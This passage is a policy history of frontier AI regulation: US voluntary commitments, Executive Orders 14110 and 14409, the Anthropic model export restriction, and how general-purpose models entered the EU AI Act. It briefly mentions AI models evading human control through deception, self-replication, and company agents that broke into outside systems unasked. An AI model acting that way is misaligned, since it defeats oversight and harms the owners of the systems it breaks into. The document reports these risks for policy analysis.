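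The trouble with Washington in October supports both sides. It showed that a foreign government can interrupt Britain's access with a request, which is a reason not to rely on goodwill for public safety. It also showed that the final decision on access may be made in Washington, where an Act of Parliament has no force. Reynolds did not need to settle that question to justify waiting for the G20. But Sunak had argued for waiting until the risks were understood, and Burnham's government now claimed to understand them well enough to call them urgent, so its case for delay rested on what other countries would do.

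## United States: voluntary commitments, the 2023 executive order and its repeal

Most frontier AI developers are American, so the US government has power over companies that other governments can mostly only ask for help. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, no federal law specifically covered models of that kind. Within a year, President Joe Biden had obtained promises from the companies and ordered them to report on their largest training runs. Donald Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Sixteen months later, after a single new model had caused alarm, he signed a narrower order.

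### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after a White House meeting with the heads of leading AI companies, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised to:

1. test models before release, with their own staff and with outsiders, for dangers such as help with biological or nuclear weapons and cyber attacks
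2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) against hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
5. develop watermarks or other proof of origin for AI-generated sound and images
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, with the results of safety tests
7. study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
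8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The fifth promise did not cover text, ChatGPT's main output. The companies intended to keep all eight promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed the scope of the commitments between the first two rounds. The July 2023 commitments applied to models more powerful overall than any yet released, including GPT-4, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept them without taking any action. The September commitments applied to any model more powerful than the company's own current best,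 so they also called for action from the smaller signatories.

### How well the companies kept them

Nobody in government was responsible for checking whether companies kept the commitments, so Wang and colleagues, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford, checked themselves. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the text. The seventh commitment, for instance, became four yes-or-no questions about whether the company supports its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, protects privacy and protects children. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave one point for each indicator if the evidence was sufficient and zero otherwise.

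The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This is worrying because someone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can remove its safeguards and has no reason to keep the company's commitments.

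But the scores measure disclosure, and the companies had promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment. A company with excellent defences against spies may have good reasons not to describe them. Some of the zeros also belong to firms such as Palantir and Salesforce, which mostly do not train large models and had few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues accept both points. Their strongest criticism is that the White House asked for promises in vague language, gave the same text to very different businesses, and created no way for the public to find out what the companies did afterwards. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour, since a company might have tested its models without them.

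### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. The order set out eight principles, starting with safety and security, and gave departments a long list of tasks with deadlines.

The part on frontier models relied on a new term, "dual-use foundation model". This meant a foundation model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example brought loss of control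 into an American document with legal effect, when a year earlier the government's main documents on AI had not mentioned it. Models with safeguards still met the definition, which was sensible because users often find ways round them.

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will meet a definition like this, so Biden also set computing thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department replaced them. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This was above outside estimates for GPT-4, so the requirement was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, but what they learn is closer to what someone designing a pathogen would need.

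Above the threshold, a company had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them
- who held the model's weights, and how the holder secured them
- the results of safety tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, for finding and exploiting software flaws, and for the ability to copy itself

Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. Such a cluster, running continuously, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Officials would therefore know where a reportable model could be trained, even before a developer announced one.

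The duty stopped at reporting. A company whose tests went badly had to disclose the results and could then release the model.

Most of the order dealt with other matters. Biden wrote that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" AI that disadvantages people already denied equal opportunity, and said it would build on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. He told the Justice Department to study AI in criminal justice, and other departments to write guidance on tenant screening and on hiring by federal contractors. He also warned against using AI to surveil workers or make their jobs worse, supported collective bargaining, and asked the Labor Department to write principles that employers could follow.

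Apart from the reporting duty, the strictest rules applied to the government's own use of AI, because a president can instruct federal agencies directly. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. It gave them until December to put minimum safeguards on AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

### What a president can do alone

In an executive order, the president tells federal departments how to use the powers and money that Congress has already given them. The president cannot use an order to create a licensing system, a new offence or a new budget, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

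To put a duty on private companies, Biden therefore needed an existing law, and he chose the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. The act lets the government prioritise military orders and lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but few executives would risk prison. On the four levels set out earlier, this was binding law, though a limited form of it.

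Republican politicians and industry groups objected that Congress had meant the act for emergencies and military supply, and that Biden was using it to regulate a commercial product indefinitely. They had a reasonable argument, since a power to survey an industry is an odd basis for permanent oversight of it. No court ruled on whether this use of the act was legal. But a model that helps people make weapons is a matter of national defence, and asking for test results is a modest use of a law that lets the government direct factories. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the chip controls, proposed a standing rule requiring developers to report every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

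### Congress in 2023

Only a statute could have given the order a firmer basis, and for much of 2023 one seemed possible. On 16 May Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license models above a certain level of capability and revoke their licences if necessary. In July Dario Amodei, testifying beside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for an independent body that would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models.

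Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, took a different approach. Between September and December he held nine private "insight forums", where senators heard from executives, researchers, trade unionists and civil rights advocates. At the first, he asked whether government had a role in regulating AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Like the extinction statement, the question was broad enough that people could agree on it while disagreeing about practical measures.

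After the forums, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. They left the regulation of frontier models to the Senate's committees, and no bill on the subject became law.

Several obstacles hindered legislation. Senators who wanted to license frontier models competed for time with senators who cared more about faked election videos, children's safety or copyright. Licensing also had determined opponents, including developers of open models, who suspected that Altman's proposal would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. A bill would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate and then a majority in the House, which spent three weeks of October 2023 without a speaker. By the time the roadmap appeared, a presidential election was six months away. These causes are hard to rank,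 but the forums took up the months when public attention was greatest, and the senators who ran them had no draft law at the end.

Congress has not passed legislation to replace the order. In January 2026, members of a House subcommittee were still gathering material for future legislation, according to the House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). That July, the Congressional Research Service cited proposals for mandatory testing before release, but no law requiring it.

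### Repeal

The Republican party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's measures. The reporting duty lapsed with the repeal, less than fifteen months after it began.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He made it national policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance", told agencies to find and undo any actions under the old order that conflicted with this, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. The new order did not mention weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. Taken alone, it suggests that the American position had returned to what it was before ChatGPT.

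The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 is mostly about growth through fewer rules, faster permits for data centres, and exports of American technology. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, describes three accompanying orders on data centres, exports and government purchases of language models. The last required the models to be ideologically neutral. The plan also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

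The Trump administration kept much of Biden's concern about catastrophic misuse in its 2025 AI Action Plan. It recommended that the government test whether frontier models could help with cyber attacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It also proposed a research programme on how to understand and control AI systems. These were recommendations to agencies and imposed no duties on developers. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, stressed the plan's reliance on export controls and security screening against foreign adversaries.

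### What survived

Repeal removed less than the headlines suggested:

- **The promises of 2023.** As Wang and colleagues note, nobody withdrew them when Trump revoked the order. They had never depended on it.
- **Testing by agreement.** In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The institute there that did the testing continued under a new name.
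- **Rules for the government's own AI.** In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance but kept chief AI officers and risk assessments for "high-impact" uses.
- **The number 10^26.** California's legislature used it in 2025 to define the frontier models covered by its own safety law.

Some states were now passing laws on AI, a subject the federal government had left alone, and companies complained of conflicting rules. Congress considered a ban on state AI laws in 2025, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. In December Trump issued an order on state AI laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Like Biden's order, it was limited by the president's powers, which allow him to send government lawyers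 to challenge a state law in court but not to repeal it.

The repeal of the 2023 executive order in January 2025 ended, among other things, companies' duty to report and most of the order's work on civil rights. The reporting duty was the only measure that had given officials a right to know about a dangerous model, so without it they depended on companies to tell them voluntarily.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

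That arrangement came under strain in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. The main fear was its ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 4 May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter three years earlier, welcomed the news the next day. In Hardin's *White House working group on AI* (2026), the institute called Mythos a wake-up call and took the report as an admission that large technology companies could not regulate themselves.

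*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. The main change favoured the companies. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

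In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), Trump still blamed his predecessor for burdening developers, but acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Much of the order is about defending against cyberattacks. It required agencies to secure their own networks and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government share what they learn about software flaws and coordinate repairs. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

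The section on frontier models works in stages:

1. Within 60 days, officials design classified benchmarks, standard tests that measure how good a model is at cyber operations, and decide what score is high enough to matter.
2. A developer may ask the government to assess a model that is still in development.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
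4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders can use the model before attackers have anything similar.

Every step is voluntary for the company, and Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners. The public release may come later, and the order sets no period for it.

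Observers disagreed about how much the order changed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) treated it mainly as a continuation, since federal policy still relied on voluntary tests and partnerships. Cameron is right that the government's view of the danger had changed. Trump had set a national AI policy in January 2025 without mentioning any dangers, and he now had the National Security Agency looking for them. But the order added no legal obligations for developers, so the Congressional Research Service is right about the law.

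### The two orders compared

| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attack, evasion of human control; also discrimination, fraud, privacy and harm to workers | Cyber attack, and theft of American technology |
| Agency in charge | The Commerce Department, with NIST writing the guidance on testing | The NSA decides which models count; the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security help design the system |
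| Threshold | 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for biological data | A score on classified cyber benchmarks |
| Legal force for developers | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act, but no power to stop a release | None; access is voluntary, and the order authorises no licensing |

The change of threshold has some merit, because a direct test would catch a small, efficient model that was very good at hacking, whereas Biden's rule would have missed it. But a developer cannot learn a model's score until the model can be tested, and outsiders cannot check a classified score.

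The two systems also miss different risks. A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at explaining how to make a biological virus would not count as a covered frontier model, however dangerous it was. Tests of cyber skill also do not show whether a model will attack something without being asked. This issue became urgent within months, when American companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. Trump's instruction to prosecutors does not address it either, because it concerns people who use AI to commit crimes.

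The Congressional Research Service describes an overall shift from safety to security, and the agencies in charge fit that description. NIST publishes most of its work and has no secrets to protect. The NSA's unmatched experience with cyberattacks is a good reason to consult it, but it also has an interest in keeping secret the flaws it can exploit.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres with security clearance and no funding from the developers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards as third parties. It also wanted NIST to publish the qualifications for a trusted partner, since early access to a powerful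 model is valuable and the order has no criteria for granting it.

### Binding power by another route

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that contained no compulsory measures, the administration directed Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by switching both off for every user. The directive relied on export controls, the kind of power the Commerce Department had used against Chinese chip buyers in 2022.

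A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable 5 had led to the directive, and accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A group of cybersecurity executives asked for the restriction to be lifted within days, arguing that it could help America's adversaries (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*). The restriction on foreign nationals also covered cybersecurity defenders in allied countries. The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic was selling a later Fable model to the public by November.

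The episode went further than anything Biden did. His order could make a company report a dangerous model, while Trump's officials took two models off the market within a day, without a published standard or a hearing. Still, export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. Congress designed them to keep technology away from foreigners, so on its face the directive did not address any danger from American users. Companies also cannot prepare to meet a standard that the government has not published.

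The voluntary system had a similar problem, because the White House kept its testing framework secret. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete and that industry would discuss it the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it, arguing that rules for reviewing frontier AI should be public (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October.

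Classifying the tests themselves is defensible, because developers who knew the questions could train for them, and attackers could learn which flaws the government worries about. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether a company that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The second question mattered in practice for Britain, whose institute had just had trouble over access.

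Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The order explicitly rules out licensing, but there is some support for Conner's description. Developers that watched the government shut down Anthropic's best models may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

### The autumn of 2026

Trump's own remarks on AI risk varied that autumn. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Two weeks later he brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign a safety accord.

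Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the accord beside the president on 29 September. Under it, their companies would strengthen internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee it, and promised that day never to stifle the technology. The signatories acknowledged in the text that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

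Some of the steps repeated what the companies already did or had promised. The commitments of 2023, however, had nobody to check them. The outside auditor partly fixes this, but it reports to the company's own directors, so the public may learn no more than it did in 2023. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, who thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk. Amodei, who had just signed, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

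On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he wanted agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). This is a wider group than the security agencies of the June order. The Federal Trade Commission also enforces consumer protection and competition law, and can punish companies that deceive the public about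 their products.

In early November Trump sounded more open to rules, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Eleven days later Andy Burnham set out his guardrails in London. His plan for an international compact depended on persuading Trump.

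## European Union: how general-purpose models entered the AI Act

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, the EU, unlike the UK and the US, had a draft AI law that could still be changed. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI and placed almost no requirements on the underlying models. The Act that came into force in August 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the developers of the most powerful ones. Lawmakers had started work on rules for these models a year before ChatGPT's release, and they nearly dropped them a month before the final deal.

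### The drafts before ChatGPT

The Commission invited comments on its proposal in 2021, and by August some respondents had warned that the proposal did not address models that cut across its high-risk categories. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, was among the groups that gave this warning. Uuk heads European policy at the institute.

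Slovenia wrote the first provision on general-purpose AI, Article 52a, in November 2021, when it held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, which prepares the Council's drafts. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article mainly confirmed that the Act did not cover AI systems merely for being general-purpose. Duties began only when someone marketed or used such a system for a purpose that the Act regulated. If a recruitment firm used a language model to rank applicants, the firm, not the model's developer, would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen.

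France took over the presidency in January 2022 and moved some of the burden to developers. Its draft applied certain high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use as a high-risk system or build into one. The Czech presidency, which followed in July, at one point proposed that such systems meet all the high-risk requirements.

Ministers adopted a weaker position on 6 December 2022. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had worked out the details in a separate legal act. A provider could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

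All these drafts judged risk by how a system was used. The Council's members disagreed about whether the developer or the business that built on the model should be responsible for a high-risk use. Nobody had yet proposed a duty that depended on what the model could do. A model able to help someone make a pathogen would have attracted no special attention, because the high-risk list covered areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

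### Parliament's article on foundation models

The European Parliament had been discussing general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022. In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members who led its work on the Act, proposed to treat any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, rightly objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. For example, a chatbot that writes a wedding speech would have faced the same rules as software that screens job applicants.

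Parliament dropped the idea and wrote a separate set of duties, which it adopted on 14 June 2023 as Article 28b. It was the first draft to use the term "foundation model". Providers of these models would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with help from independent experts
- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity
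- document the model for regulators and for the businesses that build on it
- limit and record its use of energy

Providers of generative models such as ChatGPT also had to tell people that content was AI-generated and to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Unlike any earlier draft, Article 28b placed duties on a model's developer regardless of what others later did with the model. It applied to every foundation model, so the developer of a start-up's first model had to meet the same duties as the developer of GPT-4. It did not single out weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. Parliament's members were thinking mostly of biased, unreliable or opaque models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, who said the aim was to cover the whole value chain,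 so that developers would catch problems such as language bias early, wherever the model was later used.

### The trilogue and von der Leyen's speech

Parliament and the Council now had different texts, but both must pass the same text for it to become EU law. They usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a negotiation between small teams from each, with the Commission officially acting as mediator. The negotiators work from a table with one column for each institution's text and a fourth for the compromise. The public cannot attend, and sees the drafts only if somebody leaks them. Parliament and the Council then vote on the result, which they rarely change.

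Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave the annual State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, during the third month of the trilogue on the AI Act. She read the extinction statement to Parliament, noted how many developers and academics had signed it, and warned that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected. She called for a global panel on AI modelled on the one that assesses climate science, and promised European start-ups access to the EU's supercomputers.

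In 2021 the Commission wanted to intervene only where there was already cause for concern or soon would be. Now its president was repeating a warning about human extinction in her most important speech of the year. The speech proposed no amendment to the Act, so it is evidence only of a change in rhetoric.

By mid-October the negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities go beyond the state of the art and which people may not yet fully understand. Their providers would have faced regular outside testing and independent audits. Agreement on a tiered system seemed close at the trilogue of 24 October, according to Taylor Wessing. Parliament was giving up its plan for one set of rules for all foundation models in return for placing the strictest duties on the companies whose models had the most influence on society.

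Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. The draft would require all providers to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers in the top tier would also have to assess systemic risks, undergo audits and register their models in a public database. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define the top tier. The Council wanted to give the Commission 18 months to do it, while Parliament wanted the law itself to define it.

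### The objection from France, Germany and Italy

On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's technical working group, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments wanted developers to regulate themselves through a code of conduct. They argued that rules for models were a "regulation within regulation" that broke with the Act's principle of regulating uses.

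Mistral and Aleph Alpha had a great deal to do with this. Mistral, a Paris start-up with about 18 employees that November, had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding in the spring. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that the Act would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate costs and liability. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had just announced $500 million in funding. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

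Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued that they were already far behind the Americans in computing power, money and data, and that compliance would slow them further. This was a good argument against Parliament's June text, since paperwork that Google would hardly notice can occupy a large part of an 18-person company. But it was a poor one against the November draft, whose expensive duties would have fallen mainly on the leading American developers. The two companies had a reason to object to that draft only if they expected to reach the top tier, by which point they would no longer have been small.

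They were also less independent of American technology companies than the talk of European champions suggested. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was a major investor in Mistral, and in February 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers but replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final Act. Ordinary models would need only a "model card" describing how they work. Models with systemic risk, to be identified at first by their training compute, would get extra monitoring. The draft provided for codes of practice and did not mention penalties.

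### The deal and the two tiers

The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December 2023 and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. The negotiators settled the rules for models in the first 22 hours. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, wrote that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The Act kept the codes that the three governments wanted, but as a way for companies to comply with binding duties rather than as a replacement for them. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May.

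The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider's duties depend on whether its model has systemic risk and, if not, on whether the provider releases it under a free and open-source licence.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
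| Keep technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
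| Protect the model against attack and theft | No | No | Yes |

Systemic risk in the Act means large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread through the many products built on them. The Act's introductory notes, which guide courts but are not binding, list examples including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, models that copy themselves, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", bias and disinformation. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention loss of control over general-purpose models, so this was a change in the EU's official position, and the duties that came with it were legally binding.

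### How the threshold works

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Some early reports of the deal, including Agence Europe's, wrongly described this threshold as a computing speed. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

A simple formula gives a good estimate:

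training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Two models from Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, fall on opposite sides of the European line:

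| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Estimated compute | 6.3 × 10^24 | About 3.8 × 10^25 |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | Below, at 63% of it | Above, at 3.8 times |
| American threshold of 2023, 10^26 | Below | Below, at 38% of it |

The larger model would therefore have been subject to full duties in Europe but no reporting duty under President Biden's order, even if the order had still been in force. The smaller one could have crossed the European threshold at the same size if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

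The threshold can also miss capable models, because the formula counts only the parameters a model uses on each token, and some models use only a fraction of theirs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Yet it outscored Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on most standard tests.

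The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, based on factors such as the model's capabilities and number of users. It can also change the threshold without a new law. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks. The threshold therefore determines which companies must notify the Commission, and the Commission can correct errors in either direction if it has enough staff to find them.

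### What the lobbyists got

Companies tried to influence the Act at every stage. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, published the most detailed account, *Byte by byte*, in November 2023, while the trilogue was stalled. The group counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament had registered that year, up to mid-October. Of these, 185 were with industry and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. In March, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal on general-purpose AI, members registered 67 meetings, the most of any month. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry.

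In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. TIME published the paper the following June. In 2023 OpenAI registered seven meetings with members of the European Parliament. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, recalled that the company showed her what ChatGPT could do, assured her that it did everything it could to make AI safe, and asked for flexibility. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked American senators for an agency that could license powerful models. Later that month he said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not, a threat he withdrew within days. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since he could favour licences for future models and dislike European paperwork for present ones, but he was much more enthusiastic about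 a possible American law than about the bill the EU was already negotiating.

Counts of meetings measure access and not influence. A better test is to compare what companies asked for with the final Act:

- Microsoft wanted to remove the references to independent experts, and the American government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act requires evaluations but lets companies do them themselves.
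- Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the rules on disclosing copyrighted training material. A public summary of training content is nevertheless compulsory, even for open-source models.
- Google and Microsoft wanted transparency rules to cover only images, sound and video, or deepfakes. They lost, and chatbots must tell people that they are machines.
- Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, which it compared to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. The tier survived.
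- Microsoft asked for an exemption for models that are not on the market. The final Act leaves out research, testing and development before release.

Before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the industry had largely prevented the requirements it disliked, although the result was more mixed. The companies kept outsiders from getting a guaranteed right to check their models, perhaps what they most wanted, but failed to keep the models out of the law. It is impossible to say which exemptions the lobbying produced, because governments have their own reasons to protect research and the Council had favoured rules based on use since 2021.

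### Whether ChatGPT blindsided the lawmakers

Critics of the Act often argue that ChatGPT caught its drafters unprepared and proved that regulators always lag behind new products. Gstrein and colleagues make the more moderate claim that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Uuk replies that lawmakers already knew about the gap and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore".

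Uuk is not neutral, since he helped shape these provisions, but the dates support his account. The Slovenian draft is a year older than ChatGPT. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, but the text is in a document dated 25 November, five days before the release. OpenAI had also sent officials a paper about GPT-3 and the Act that September, which suggests that people in Brussels were already thinking about general-purpose models.

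Still, lawmakers had identified only part of the problem before ChatGPT, when they were dividing responsibility for high-risk uses between a developer and its customers. The idea that the most capable models needed stricter rules because of their capabilities entered the text only in the autumn of 2023, after GPT-4, the two open letters and von der Leyen's speech. Parliament and the Council adapted well, but they could do so because the Act was behind schedule. The critics have a point here, since the EU would probably have passed a law with no rules on catastrophic risk from models if it had finished the Act before 2023.

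### The code of practice

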